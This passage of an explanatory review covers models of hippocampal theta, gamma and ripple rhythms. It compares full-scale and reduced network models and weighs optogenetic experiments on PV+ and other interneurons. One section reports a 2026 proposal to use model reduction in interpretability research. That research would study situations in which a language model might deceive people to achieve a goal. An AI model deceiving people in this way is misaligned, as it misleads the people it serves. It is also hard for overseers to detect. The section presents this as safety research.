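| Outside input to PV+ cells | None | Strong |
| PV+ cell types | One, standing for all | Basket, axo-axonic and bistratified |

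The all-basket-cell network most likely fell silent because of the input to its interneurons. In the small model, PV+ cells fire only when pyramidal cells excite them, so they cannot suppress the pyramidal cells before a burst begins. Each PV+ basket cell in the full-scale model receives about 6,000 connections from CA3, so this outside input can drive strong inhibition before any pyramidal cell fires, as in a PING network with overdriven interneurons.

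Adaptation could matter too. The small model needs at least some adaptation to end each burst, but the full-scale model's pyramidal cells show none under a steady current. Restoring the balance between excitation and inhibition might therefore make these cells fire, but not at theta frequency.

Third, the models may disagree only about basket cells. The small model's PV+ cell represents all fast-firing PV+ interneurons, while the 2016 conversion left only basket cells. If theta depends on how bistratified cells connect, two cell types might be enough, as long as the second is bistratified.

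A direct test would remove the outside input to interneurons in the all-basket-cell network and vary the input to the pyramidal cells. If theta returned, the 2016 result would reflect how the team drove the network rather than a need for diverse interneurons. If the pyramidal cells fired normally but without theta, the next steps would be to give them adaptation and then replace the basket cells with bistratified cells. The reverse experiment is easier. It only requires adding outside input to the small model's PV+ cells and checking whether theta stops.

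### Using the small model to explore the large one

Chatzikalymniou and colleagues did not run these tests, but they used the small model to decide what to vary in the full-scale one. They first compared connection probabilities. In the full-scale model, a PV+ basket cell connects to a given pyramidal cell with a probability of 0.0031, about twice the 0.0015 for the reverse connection. This agrees with the 2017 prediction.

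The largest differences they found were in the strength of connections between pyramidal cells and in the outside input, so they explored these in a tenth of the full-scale model. With its original settings, this fragment was overactive. Cutting the input rate from 0.65 to 0.26 spikes per second produced weak, noisy theta with peaks at 3.7 and 9.2 Hz. The team then varied the strength of the synapses between pyramidal cells and of the synapses carrying outside input to these cells. For each combination, they chose the input rate that gave the most theta power. This counts as tuning by the definition used here. Tuning is reasonable for studying a mechanism, but it does not add evidence that theta is emergent.

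Across 50 of the resulting networks, the frequency rose by about 0.7 Hz for each extra nanoampere of net current into the pyramidal cells, and the correlation had a magnitude of 0.9. The team concluded that this current controls the frequency. But the net current includes excitation and inhibition from cells that take part in the rhythm, so the rhythm also affects the current. Injecting a known extra current into the pyramidal cells would test whether the current itself changes the frequency.

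The team also concluded that pyramidal cells start the rhythm, because they burst at theta frequency in the fragment before most interneurons fired rhythmically. Pyramidal cells also start the rhythm in the small model, but there they stop and restart through adaptation, which cannot explain the bursts in the fragment if its cells do not adapt. Chatzikalymniou and colleagues suggest that other properties of the pyramidal cells are responsible. One candidate is the h-current, which flows when a cell's voltage drops and pushes it back up.

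*eLife*'s reviewers disagreed about how much the comparison achieved. One considered the approach sensible and essentially accepted its reasoning. Another called it "illustrative rather than definitive" because the team had explored only a few of the available parameters. The third objected that cutting out a piece of a large model is not a systematic reduction, and that without one, the large and small models are "simply two different models". That reviewer also thought that validating one model with data from another provided only circumstantial support.

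In their reply, Chatzikalymniou and colleagues conceded that the fragment was not a systematic reduction. They defended the full-scale model as a stand-in for the biology and split the work into two papers, both published in 2021. Their defence is reasonably good for the connection probabilities, which came from anatomical data, although a prediction about which of two numbers is larger has a fair chance of being right by luck. The defence is weaker for the mechanism, because the full-scale model may itself produce theta differently from the tissue.

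### A population model with a leading role for CCK+ cells

The group later built a reduced model using cell types from the full-scale model. *Cell-type-specific contributions to theta-gamma coupled rhythms in the hippocampus* describes its four equations, one each for the average firing rate of pyramidal cells, bistratified cells, PV+ basket cells and CCK+ basket cells. Each rate depends on the other populations' rates 5 ms earlier. The team searched over the strengths of the nine connections, found 200 combinations that produced theta and gamma together, and chose ten for closer study.

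They then analysed pairs of populations separately. Pyramidal and bistratified cells together produced theta. When pyramidal cells were paired with PV+ basket cells, the basket cells oscillated at gamma frequency while the pyramidal cells stayed silent. This fits the idea that the choice of PV+ cell matters. Pyramidal cells were also silent in the 2016 network of basket cells.

CCK+ cells start the combined rhythm by inhibiting the PV+ basket cells, which releases the pyramidal cells from inhibition. Silencing CCK+ cells from the beginning prevented the rhythm in all ten versions of the model, and a brief burst of CCK+ activity started it. Once the rhythm was running, silencing them stopped it in only three versions. In this model, CCK+ cells are therefore necessary for starting the rhythm but usually not for keeping it going. Silencing them in the full-scale model after theta has begun would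 test whether this distinction holds there.

However, the modellers partly built this role in. They accepted a combination only if theta disappeared when they removed any one of four connections, including the one from CCK+ to PV+ basket cells. They took this requirement from simulations with the full-scale model. The small model can suggest how CCK+ cells might start a rhythm, but its dependence on that connection is not independent evidence that real CA1 needs it. *eLife*'s assessment of an earlier version criticised the CCK+ evidence but called combining detailed and reduced models "a powerful approach".

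### Reducing one neuron to three features

A reduction is easier to check when researchers derive it directly from the detailed model. *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons* (Bast, Fruengel and colleagues, 2024) does this for neurons in the part of rat cortex that responds to whiskers. The researchers simulated single neurons in detail, each receiving thousands of inputs along its branches, then searched for the input features that best predicted a spike.

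The method groups active synapses by whether they excite or inhibit, by their distance from the cell body in steps of 50 micrometres, and by how many milliseconds ago they were active. It finds a weight for each distance and time, then adds up the weighted inputs. Excitation had the most influence about 4 ms before a possible spike and inhibition about 9 ms before, while synapses more than 500 micrometres away had almost none. The reduced model subtracts a penalty if the cell has fired recently and converts the result into a probability of firing.

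The reduced models predicted whether a whisker touch would make a simulated neuron spike within 25 ms. Their accuracy averaged 90.9 per cent across seven results and ranged from 85.0 to 96.7 per cent. The highest figure, often rounded to 97 per cent, is for one simulated neuron. These figures measure agreement with the detailed simulations. The evidence from real neurons is less direct. Across nine whiskers, the reduced models' average response probabilities had a correlation of 0.77 with those in recordings.

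To explain the detailed model rather than just imitate it accurately, a reduced model should also predict what happens when someone changes a part. Bast and colleagues removed the touch-evoked input from one group of cells deep in the cortex, and the reduced models responded less, especially to neighbouring whiskers. Their earlier experiments had found the same effect in the detailed simulation and in living rats. The reduced models therefore explain something about how the neuron uses its inputs.

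The reduced model explains less about the neuron's internal machinery. When the team weakened NMDA receptors, a type of excitatory receptor, in the detailed model, they had to fit new weights for the reduced one. The original weights reflect the receptors' effect, but no separate part of them represents the receptors, so the reduced model cannot predict what weakening the receptors will do. Whether a reduced model explains the original depends on the question. The small theta network has a similar limit. It can show what adaptation would do in CA1, but it cannot explain bursts in a full-scale model whose cells do not adapt.

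### The proposal to use reduction on AI

In January 2026 a researcher who had worked on the neuron method proposed using it in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers would choose a condition that matters for safety, such as situations in which deceiving people would help a language model achieve a goal, and look for the smallest set of features that predicts the model's behaviour there. Understanding one important condition well might be more useful than understanding all of them poorly. The researcher had not tried the method on a language model and warned that some behaviours might have no simple description.

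Restricting the reduced model to one condition makes the method practical, but it is also the main risk. Bast and colleagues studied passive touches of single whiskers in anaesthetised rats, and their reduced models cannot account for bursts of spikes, which are more common in awake animals. *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins*, a 2026 paper on the wider modelling approach, uses whisker responses of the same cell type as its worked example. Similarly, a reduced model of a language model could predict deception accurately in tests but fail on different inputs in deployment. A safety researcher would need a way to recognise that the condition had changed.

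Choosing the features would also be harder in a language model, which has no grouping as obvious as the position, timing and sign of a synapse. A useful first test would be to fit a reduced model to the ordinary behaviour of a small artificial network whose mechanism researchers already know, then check whether the reduced model predicts the effects of ablations not used in the fitting.

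## Predictions that separate rival models of hippocampal ripples

A reduced model can reproduce a rhythm by the wrong mechanism, which is a serious problem for models of hippocampal ripples. At least five kinds of model oscillate at ripple frequency, and they differ in which cells set that frequency. Neuroscientists have tried to choose among them using discriminating predictions, which are observable consequences that differ between rival models. Some concern the effect of removing a component, and others concern how the frequency changes during a single ripple, which usually lasts less than a tenth of a second.

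### The ripple event

A ripple in CA1 usually starts with a burst of firing in CA3. The burst excites CA1 for about 40–100 ms and produces a slow deflection in the field potential, called a sharp wave. Meanwhile, the much faster ripple appears in the layer of CA1 that holds the pyramidal cell bodies. In *Phase-Locked Inhibition, but Not Excitation, Underlies Hippocampal Ripple Oscillations in Awake Mice*, Gan, Weng and colleagues (2017) measured ripples that averaged 154 Hz and lasted about 69 ms, or 11 cycles.

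According to *High-frequency oscillations and sequence generation in two-population models of hippocampal region CA1* (Braun and Memmesheimer, 2022), only 10–20 per cent of pyramidal cells fire during each ripple, usually once each, compared with at least 80 per cent of interneurons. PV+ basket cells often fire on every cycle. A good model has to match these firing patterns as well as the ripple frequency.

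CA3 does not seem to supply the rhythm. Its cells do not fire in time with the ripple in CA1, and isolated CA1 tissue can produce ripples. Something within CA1 must therefore divide the excitation into cycles of six or seven milliseconds.

### Five candidate pacemakers

In two accounts, pyramidal cells set the ripple's rhythm. In the first, gap junctions connect their axons, or output fibres. A spike crosses from one axon to another and travels backwards to the cell body, so firing spreads without synapses. In the second, dendrites amplify their input. When enough spikes reach a dendrite within two or three milliseconds, it produces its own spike, which can make the cell fire. A group of pyramidal cells firing together can then trigger another group, and each such step produces one cycle of the ripple.

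In two other accounts, interneurons set the ripple's rhythm. In the feedback account, they form the delayed inhibitory loop described by the theory of coupled neurons, and their mutual inhibition is strong enough to sustain the rhythm as long as the drive from CA3 is high enough. *Hippocampal CA1 Ripples as Inhibitory Transients* (Malerba, Krishnan and colleagues, 2016) proposes the ringing account, in which mutual inhibition is too weak to sustain a rhythm. A sudden rise in drive makes the interneurons fire together, and they keep firing at a rate set mainly by the drive. Noise and differences between the cells soon put them out of step, and the ripple fades.

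The fifth account is a loop between pyramidal cells and interneurons, like PING but faster.

The table gives the simplest prediction of each account. The column on excitation assumes that experimenters block excitatory synapses and drive the interneurons directly.

| Account | No synaptic excitation | No inhibition | No gap junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axonal gap junctions | Ripple continues | Continues, perhaps abnormally | Stops |
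| Amplifying dendrites | Stops | Continues, perhaps abnormally | Continues |
| Interneuron feedback | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Interneuron ringing | Continues briefly | Interneurons ring, but pyramidal cells do not follow | Continues |
| Pyramidal–interneuron loop | Stops | Stops | Continues |

Removing only the synapses between interneurons would separate the feedback model from the ringing model. The feedback model cannot oscillate without these synapses, but Malerba and colleagues still obtained ripples in their ringing model, though usually shorter ones. Drugs are poorly suited to this test in tissue because those that block inhibition between interneurons also block the interneurons' inhibition of pyramidal cells.

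### Removing gap junctions and inhibition

The evidence so far does not favor the gap-junction account. Malerba and colleagues cite recordings from gap-junction-deficient mice, which still had ripples at about the normal frequency. This is strong evidence against the account if the mutation removed the junctions the account requires. The evidence that those junctions exist is also weak. Dye can pass between the axons of CA1 pyramidal cells, but according to Braun and Memmesheimer there is no conclusive evidence of the junctions in the cells' fine structure.

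This account also predicts that spikes travelling backwards from an axon leave small deflections, called spikelets, in the voltage of the cell body (Hulse, 2016). Braun and Memmesheimer cite experiments on living animals which indicate that spikes during ripples instead start in the usual way, from excitation arriving at the cell.

Blocking inhibition abolishes ripples or turns them into epileptic activity. This fits the feedback account and the pyramidal–interneuron loop, but it does not rule out the pyramidal accounts, because pyramidal cells may set the rhythm and still need inhibition to prevent runaway firing.

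The epileptic activity is also easy to mistake for a surviving ripple. *Collapsing Perisomatic Inhibition Leads to Epileptic Fast-Ripple Oscillations Caused by Pseudosynchronous Firing* (Schlingloff, Freund and colleagues, 2025) compared normal ripples in slices of mouse CA3 with the "fast ripples" that appear in epileptic tissue. The two overlap in frequency, although fast ripples are faster on average. The team injected a drug that blocks inhibition into a small area around one electrode, leaving the rest of the slice in its normal state. Ripple power at that electrode fell by 49 per cent, while fast-ripple power hardly changed.

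The team attributes fast ripples to pyramidal cells that start similar bursts of spikes almost simultaneously. Because the bursts are alike, their spikes line up without rhythmic inhibition to time them. Oscillations at nearly the same frequency can therefore have different causes, so an oscillation that persists after inhibition is lost may not be the original ripple.

The local injection shows that inhibitory currents supply much of the ripple recorded at the electrode. It could not show whether the whole network would keep its rhythm without inhibition, because the surrounding tissue kept oscillating.

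### Do ripples need pyramidal cells?

Optogenetics allows a more selective test. Researchers make one type of cell produce a light-sensitive protein, then use light to excite or silence those cells. In *Mechanisms of sharp wave initiation and ripple generation*, Schlingloff, Káli and colleagues used this method on PV+ cells in slices of mouse CA3. Exciting these cells evoked ripples even with excitatory transmission blocked, and silencing them interrupted or prevented ripples. The team concluded that PV+ cells are necessary and sufficient for the rhythm.

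Experiments on CA1 in living rodents gave nearly the opposite result. As Braun and Memmesheimer describe them, exciting a small group of pyramidal cells produced ripple-like oscillations. Exciting interneurons produced no ripples in the field potential and stopped ripples that had already started. Ripples also required pyramidal cells to excite interneurons. These results favour the model in which ripples arise from a loop between pyramidal cells and interneurons.

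The conflict may depend partly on how the experimenters measured a ripple. When they excited interneurons in living animals, some spikes became coordinated at ripple frequency, although the field potential showed no ripple. Similarly, in Malerba and colleagues' model, driving only the interneurons made them oscillate but silenced the pyramidal cells. With half the interneurons driven, the ripple in the field potential was only about a tenth of its usual size. CA1 in the living animals may therefore have had an interneuron rhythm too weak to show in the field potential.

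One likely reason that driving interneurons produced a visible ripple in the slices is that the light reached so many of them. It covered the whole slice, and about 88 per cent of PV+ cells carried the light-sensitive protein, whereas Malerba's group thinks that experiments in living animals reach well under half of the interneurons. The slices also came from CA3, which may not work like CA1.

Schieferstein and colleagues doubt the loop for a different reason, which is that it may be too slow. A signal that passes through pyramidal cells must cross two synapses per cycle, and the longer delay should slow the rhythm towards gamma. They know of no model with realistic delays in which such a loop reaches ripple frequency unless the interneurons also inhibit one another. When experimenters excited only pyramidal cells in living animals, the oscillation ran at about 150 Hz for some 25 ms and then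 slowed to about 80 Hz, which fits this objection.

However, Hu, Hostetler and Agmon (2023), in *Ultrafast (400 Hz) network oscillations induced in mouse barrel cortex*, found an even faster oscillation that seems to depend on rhythmic excitation. When they stimulated fibres from the thalamus in slices of the cortex that processes whisker signals, excitatory cells and fast-firing interneurons fired in alternation at about 400 Hz, and the excitatory cells received alternating excitation and inhibition. Each response had only two to five cycles, so it may depend on the strong initial volley in a way that an eleven-cycle ripple cannot. Still, the result makes it less convincing to claim that interactions between excitatory cells and interneurons are generally too slow.

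Many recent models combine the mechanisms. *Dissecting the Synapse- and Frequency-Dependent Network Mechanisms* (2018) describes a model of CA3 and CA1 in which ripples emerge from pyramidal spikes paced by recurrent inhibition. Braun and Memmesheimer found that adding pyramidal cells to an interneuron model was not enough to produce realistic firing. When CA3 input arrived as a broad wave, the network could oscillate at ripple frequency, but too many pyramidal cells fired. Firing became sparse when each pyramidal cell received the input as a short pulse, at different times for different cells. Dendrites that amplify CA3 input could create such pulses, so they might matter even if they do not set the rhythm.

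### Which currents follow the ripple

Gan and colleagues looked for the rhythm in the currents that reach pyramidal cells. They recorded from 17 cells in awake mice, holding each cell near the reversal potential of inhibitory synapses (−70 mV) to isolate excitation and near that of excitatory synapses (+10 mV) to isolate inhibition.

The peak conductance during a ripple averaged 6.0 nanosiemens for inhibition and 1.8 for excitation. The ratio of inhibition to excitation within individual cells averaged 4.1. Larger ripples came with stronger inhibition (a correlation of 0.40) but not with stronger excitation (−0.08).

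Inhibition could be strong but steady, so the ratio alone is weak evidence about the pacemaker. The timing of currents within each cycle is more useful. Inhibitory currents tended to begin late in the rising phase of the ripple, while excitatory currents began about equally often at all phases.

Both accounts predict rhythmic inhibition, because interneurons would also fire rhythmically if they were following pyramidal cells. But the amplifying-dendrite account also requires pyramidal cells to excite one another in time with the ripple, and Gan's group found no sign of this. The group could have missed a few such inputs, because only 1–2 per cent of possible connections between CA1 pyramidal cells exist and currents shrink on their way to the cell body. The group's negative result is also evidence against the idea that CA3 sends CA1 a ready-made ripple.

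The recordings were consistent with both interneuron feedback and the loop. In each cycle, pyramidal cells fire at the trough of the ripple, PV+ cells fire soon afterwards, and the inhibition arrives last. A loop would produce this order, but so would interneuron feedback, because pyramidal cells that merely follow the interneurons will fire when inhibition is weakest, just before the next interneuron volley. Since the cycle repeats, each event both precedes and follows the others, so their order alone cannot identify the cause.

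Gan and colleagues then used light to silence PV+ cells. The inhibitory conductance fell from 9.5 to 5.6 nanosiemens, and the remaining inhibitory currents lost their preferred phase. Ripples shortened from 89 to 81 ms, but their frequency did not change. PV+ cells may still set the frequency, because the silencing was incomplete and the frequency of a delayed loop depends mainly on the delay, so weaker inhibition need not change it much.

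The change in duration may also combine two opposite effects. English, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reciprocal interactions between CA1 pyramidal and axo-axonic cells control sharp wave-ripple events*, silenced only axo-axonic cells, one type of PV+ interneuron. Ripples became longer and stronger, and more pyramidal cells took part, while the frequency again stayed the same. If Gan's group silenced axo-axonic cells along with basket cells, silencing the basket cells may have shortened ripples by more than the 8 ms the group measured. English and colleagues suggest that axo-axonic cells limit how many pyramidal cells join a ripple, while other interneurons, probably basket cells, set its rhythm.

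### Why the frequency falls within a ripple

A ripple's frequency typically falls by roughly 10–60 Hz during the event, although most of these experiments use a single frequency for each ripple. Schieferstein and colleagues estimate from published recordings that the frequency falls at 0.1 to 3 Hz per millisecond. This fall, called intra-ripple frequency accommodation, appears in slices and living animals, in several species and in different brain states.

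Donoso, Schmitz and colleagues (2018), in *Hippocampal ripple oscillations and inhibition-first network models*, showed that a feedback model of basket cells reproduces the fall in frequency during a ripple. Schieferstein's group worked out why, using a simpler network of 10,000 identical interneurons that all inhibit one another with a delay of 1.2 ms. To imitate a sharp wave, they raised the excitation steadily, held it for 20 ms and lowered it at the same rate. Although this drive was symmetrical in time, the network oscillated at a higher frequency in the first half than in the second.

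The explanation depends on where each cycle starts. The drive pushes the interneurons' average voltage up until some of them fire. Their inhibition arrives 1.2 ms later and pushes the average voltage down to a low point, from which the next climb begins. The length of a cycle is therefore

T = t_up + Δ

where t_up is the time the climb takes and Δ is the fixed delay. A stronger drive makes more cells fire together, which causes more inhibition and a deeper low point.

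While the drive is rising, each cycle starts from a low point set by the weaker drive of the previous cycle. That point is higher than it would be under a constant drive at the present level, so the climb is shorter and the frequency higher. While the drive is falling, each cycle starts from the lower point left by a stronger drive, so the climb takes longer. At the same level of drive, the network therefore oscillates faster when the drive is rising than when it is falling, a dependence on the recent past called hysteresis.

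The network's memory lasts only about one cycle. If the drive changes slowly, successive cycles have almost the same low point and the difference nearly disappears. Schieferstein's group confirmed this in simulations and compared the results with a simplified theory. The times in the table are approximate.

| Time for the drive to rise | Frequency slope in simulation | Frequency slope in theory |
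|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | −3.04 Hz/ms | −2.60 Hz/ms |
| 40 ms | −0.74 Hz/ms | −1.45 Hz/ms |
| 80 ms | −0.29 Hz/ms | −0.51 Hz/ms |

The theory predicts the correct direction but overestimates the slope by nearly a factor of two for the slower ramps. The team attributes this mainly to errors in the frequencies the theory predicts for constant drive.

Even the slowest ramp gives a slope within the range seen in real ripples, so finding some accommodation would be a weak test of the model. A better test is to vary how fast the drive changes and measure whether slower changes give a smaller slope. Schieferstein and colleagues propose doing this by brightening and dimming the light on PV+ cells at different speeds.

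They also predict no accommodation when a drive switches on abruptly and stays constant, because the network settles within a cycle or two. Experimenters have seen accommodation after switching on a constant light, but that light excited pyramidal cells, whose firing may have risen and fallen gradually, giving the interneurons a ramped drive. The prediction applies only when the light drives the interneurons directly.

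### What the rival models predict

In the ringing model, the frequency follows the drive directly, so a symmetrical drive should make the frequency rise and then fall by the same amount. The oscillation is strongest at the start, so the rise should be easier to see than the fall. This pattern is the opposite of accommodation.

The ringing model can produce accommodation if the drive jumps up and then declines slowly, or if the interneurons adapt strongly. Schieferstein's group considers both unlikely because measured excitatory currents take time to rise and PV+ cells in CA1 adapt little.

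Donoso and colleagues had already tested a related prediction. In the feedback model, the frequency is highest while the excitatory drive is still rising, so it should peak several milliseconds before the drive does. In the ringing model, the two should peak at about the same time. The group's recordings from mouse slices confirmed the feedback model's prediction. That result is better evidence for the model than its reproduction of accommodation, which researchers had observed before anyone showed that the model could produce it.

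One measurement from living animals is less favourable to the feedback model. In Gan's recordings, the average excitation of pyramidal cells took about 65 ms to rise from 20 to 80 per cent of its peak. The slowest ramp in the table covers the same range in about 50 ms, so the model would predict only weak accommodation if interneurons received excitation that rose this slowly. But averaging over many ripples can make a sharp rise look gradual, and interneurons may receive different input. Recording the excitation of PV+ cells in single ripples would show whether it changes fast enough.

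The ringing model predicts that a long input should not produce a long ripple. In the simulations by Malerba and colleagues, the oscillation faded after about 60 ms however long the input lasted, whereas a feedback network would keep oscillating. They took this idea from recordings in rats, in which ripples had "a highly non-variable duration" but a broad range of frequencies. But in their figures, duration varied more than frequency relative to its average (51 ± 9.4 ms, or 18 per cent, against 163.5 ± 20.6 Hz, or 13 per cent), although most ripples were close to the average length.

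They also cite slice experiments in which a steady light on PV+ cells produced an oscillation whose peaks shrank over time. Those peaks were averaged over repeated trials, and a sustained but noisy rhythm would give a similar average because its cycles drift out of alignment from one trial to the next. Single trials would show whether the oscillation itself shrinks or only the average does.

Some experiments cannot distinguish the interneuron models because both predict the same result. For example, ripple frequency in slices hardly changes when drugs alter inhibitory synapses. Donoso and colleagues reproduced this with the feedback model, and Malerba and colleagues found that longer-lasting inhibition barely slowed the ripples in their ringing model.

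Accommodation is also less useful for testing the other accounts. In models paced by pyramidal cells, the frequency would fall if spikes took longer to pass from cell to cell during the ripple. Schieferstein's group thinks this is possible, since prolonged excitation can make spikes smaller, but nobody has worked out when it would happen. A loop between pyramidal cells and interneurons might also show hysteresis. When Donoso's group excited the basket cells through local pyramidal cells, the frequency still fell within each event, but the oscillation was at 90–140 Hz, below the ripple range.

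### Average frequency and transient behaviour

Average ripple frequency is a weak test because every model has a mechanism that can set it, such as the delay between interneurons, the strength of the drive, or the time a spike takes to pass between pyramidal cells. The target range is also wide, at roughly 140–220 Hz, and even very simple equations can reach it. *Detailed study of bifurcations in a rate model* (2026) reports activity resembling a sharp wave with a ripple from excitation, inhibition and adaptation alone, in a model not intended as a detailed account of the biology.

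Transient behaviour is harder to match by accident than average frequency. Once modellers choose a delay and a connection strength that give the right average frequency, those values also determine how the network responds when the drive rises, falls or stops. An experimenter can then apply a new drive and compare the response with the model's without refitting the model.

This advantage is smaller for natural ripples, because nobody knows the exact drive and modellers can choose a shape for it that suits their model. The feedback model can even stop showing accommodation if its steady frequency rises with the drive and the drive peaks late. Driving the network with light that the experimenter controls removes much of this freedom.

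### The remaining disagreement

The evidence is now strongest against axonal gap junctions, and fairly strong against amplifying dendrites as the pacemaker. Rhythmic inhibition, much of it from PV+ cells, clearly shapes normal ripples. Between the two interneuron accounts, the timing of the frequency peak favours feedback over ringing, although that result comes from brain slices.

The role of pyramidal cells in ripples is still unsettled. *Regulation of sharp wave-ripples by cholecystokinin-expressing interneurons and parvalbumin-expressing basket cells* (2025) states that it is increasingly clear that normal ripples depend on interactions between excitatory and inhibitory neurons. That could be true if pyramidal cells time each cycle, but also if they only keep the interneurons active or make the rhythm large enough to detect.

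Researchers also disagree about how synchronous ripples are across the hippocampus, which Scheffer-Teixeira and Tort (2025) re-examine in *On CA1 ripple oscillations in rats and the reassessment of asynchronicity evidence*. A model of one small patch may be enough to explain the rhythm if ripples in different places are often out of sync, but if they are synchronous, a model also has to explain what coordinates the patches.

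An experiment could test the role of pyramidal cells by silencing them during a ripple while giving PV+ interneurons steady excitation about as strong, on average, as the input they lost. It would need to record the interneurons' spikes, because the ripple might disappear from the field potential even if the interneurons kept the rhythm. If the interneurons continued at about 150 Hz, pyramidal cells would be needed to excite them but not to time their spikes. If the rhythm stopped or slowed to gamma, the loop between pyramidal cells and interneurons would be the better explanation.

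## Experiments on living tissue

Much of the evidence on ripples came from optogenetics, which neuroscientists have also used to test models of gamma and theta. Switching cells off with light is the closest laboratory equivalent of muting every cell of a type in a simulation, although experimenters usually reach only some of the cells.

The light's effect depends on which protein the cells produce. Channelrhodopsin-2 is a channel that opens in blue light and lets positive ions into a neuron, which makes it fire. Halorhodopsin responds to yellow light by making the neuron's voltage more negative, which prevents spikes. Researchers target only PV+ cells by using mice in which those cells produce an enzyme called Cre. They inject a virus that carries the gene for the light-sensitive protein backwards, so cells cannot use it. Cre turns the gene the right way round, so only cells with Cre make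 the protein.

### Driving PV+ cells in the cortex

PV+ cells are central to most versions of both PING and ING, and in 2009 two groups tested that role in living mice. In *Driving fast-spiking cells induces gamma rhythm and controls sensory responses*, Cardin, Carlén and colleagues (2009) studied the part of the cortex that processes whisker signals in anaesthetised mice. They delivered one-millisecond flashes of light at rates from 8 to 200 per second and measured how much each rate raised the power of the field potential at the same frequency.

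Flashes that excited PV+ cells raised power only between about 20 and 80 Hz. They had no effect at 8 Hz, even though the cells fired reliably. Exciting pyramidal cells instead raised power at 8–24 Hz, with no significant change at higher frequencies.

The result for pyramidal cells is harder to interpret because these cells often failed to fire when the flashes came quickly. The result may also depend on which light-sensitive protein is used. *Activation of Distinct Channelrhodopsin Variants Engages Different Patterns of Network Activity* reports that exciting pyramidal cells through channelrhodopsin-2 increased activity around the gamma band, while two other light-sensitive channels produced no sustained gamma. Cardin's experiment is therefore weak evidence that pyramidal cells cannot start a gamma rhythm.

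The result for PV+ cells shows that the circuit resonates at gamma frequencies, meaning that it amplifies input at those frequencies more than at others. A circuit can resonate without generating a rhythm, just as a playground swing hangs still until someone pushes it. In the earlier delayed-loop example, with the loop just below its threshold (K = 4), a weak rhythmic input at 139 Hz changes the firing rate more than nine times as much as an equally strong input at 10 Hz.

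Cardin and colleagues also tried random flashes of light, spread evenly over a broad range of frequencies, and power rose specifically in the gamma range. This selectivity must have come from the circuit. But random flashes are a form of noise, so the result is consistent with either a noise-driven resonance or a self-sustained rhythm.

The group then blocked excitatory synapses, which largely removed the light-driven gamma from the field potential, although the PV+ cells kept firing. This result is consistent with PING, but the electrode may have failed to detect a surviving rhythm. The group measured the reversal potential of the inhibitory synapses at about −68 mV. Without excitation, pyramidal cells may rest so close to that voltage that even strong rhythmic inhibition produces little current.

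### Silencing PV+ cells and closing the loop by hand

In *Parvalbumin neurons and gamma rhythms enhance cortical circuit performance*, Sohal, Zhang and colleagues put channelrhodopsin in pyramidal cells and halorhodopsin in PV+ cells in the prefrontal cortex of anaesthetised mice. Blue flashes excited the pyramidal cells and set off bursts of gamma oscillations. Adding yellow light, which silenced PV+ cells, cut gamma power by 20 per cent without reducing power at other frequencies.

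The 20 per cent fall came from removing only roughly a quarter of the PV+ cells' output, since about 41 per cent of the cells carried halorhodopsin and the light stopped about 65 per cent of their spikes. The effect of complete silencing is unclear, and the result comes from just four recording sites in two mice.

Their second experiment tested whether feedback from PV+ cells can create a rhythm when the input has none. In brain slices, the group injected a random series of simulated excitatory currents into one pyramidal cell. Each time the cell fired, equipment flashed light on nearby PV+ cells, which inhibited the pyramidal cell about 3 ms later. The pyramidal cell's spikes became more rhythmic, but only in the gamma range.

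This is good evidence that inhibition fed back in this way is enough to produce gamma in a cell's firing, but weaker evidence that the cortex works like this, because the experimenters built the feedback loop themselves. In an intact circuit, PV+ cells respond to the combined firing of many pyramidal cells, and a single spike from one of them would rarely have such a reliable effect.

PV+ cells are also not necessary for every gamma-band rhythm. Hakim, Shamardani and Adesnik (2018), in *A neural circuit for gamma-band coherence across the retinotopic map*, found that a 30 Hz rhythm in slices of mouse visual cortex depended on interneurons containing the protein somatostatin but not on PV+ cells.

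### Fast inhibition without fast excitation

In *Fast Spiking Interneurons Autonomously Generate Fast Gamma Oscillations* (2026), Williams, Vedururu Srinivas and colleagues recorded the inhibitory currents that reach individual cells, which avoided some of the problems with the field potential. They used slices of mouse medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. To imitate theta, they stimulated the slices with light that brightened and dimmed smoothly eight times a second. The light excited both excitatory cells and interneurons.

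Within each slow cycle, cells received inhibition at a median frequency of about 90–115 Hz, depending on the cell type. The group counts anything from 40 to 140 Hz as gamma. The light changed far more slowly than that, so the circuit itself must have generated the fast rhythm. This makes the experiment a better test of whether a circuit can generate gamma than flashing a light at 40 Hz and finding more power at that frequency.

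A drug that blocks the main fast excitatory receptors eliminated the strong gamma-frequency excitation of the interneurons. Gamma-frequency inhibition continued with no significant change in median frequency, but its total power fell by about 60 per cent in the two main types of excitatory cell. In other slices, the team used light to excite only PV+ cells. Pyramidal cells again received fast rhythmic inhibition, at a median of 118 Hz, compared with 93 Hz when the light drove both populations. PV+ cells in this tissue can therefore sustain a fast rhythm by themselves, as ING requires, and excitation from other cells strengthens it.

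The group then simulated a network of 400 excitatory cells and 100 PV+ cells. With no connections from excitatory cells to interneurons, the network oscillated at 147 Hz. Adding connections of 6 nanosiemens lowered the frequency by about 10 Hz. At 60 nanosiemens, ING gave way to a slower, PING-like rhythm in which each volley from the excitatory cells recruited enough inhibition to delay the interneurons' next spikes until the excitatory cells had fired again.

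In the simulation, excitation determined whether PING or ING produced the oscillation, but the slices did not consistently show this switch. After the drug, the frequency rose in some cells, as expected from the simulation if PING had been producing the oscillation, and barely changed or fell slightly in others. Williams and colleagues estimated the real connections at 5–10 nanosiemens, much closer to the simulation's ING setting than to its PING setting.

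An earlier study of the same region had found that blocking excitation abolished gamma. The disagreement may be due to differences in reversal potential. When Williams and colleagues changed the reversal potential of the simulated synapses between interneurons from −75 to −55 mV, ING disappeared but PING survived, so slices with different reversal potentials could give opposite results in the same drug test. The experiment is also limited because the light drives the interneurons hard enough to fire without help from excitatory cells. Interneurons in the entorhinal cortex of a moving animal may or may not receive such a strong, steady drive.

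### Silencing interneurons in an isolated hippocampus

Amilhon and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment on theta that is easy to compare with the full-scale simulation. They used light to silence either the PV+ cells or the somatostatin cells in a whole mouse hippocampus that was still producing theta outside the brain. Silencing PV+ cells disrupted theta, while silencing somatostatin cells had only a modest effect. Etter and colleagues cite this work as evidence that theta within the hippocampus relies mainly on PV+ and pyramidal cells.

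The simulated silencing gave the same ranking. When Bezaire's group halved the output of the PV+ types, the rhythm moved above the theta range, whereas weakening O-LM and bistratified cells, the model's somatostatin cells, hardly changed it. (Bistratified cells belong to both groups.)

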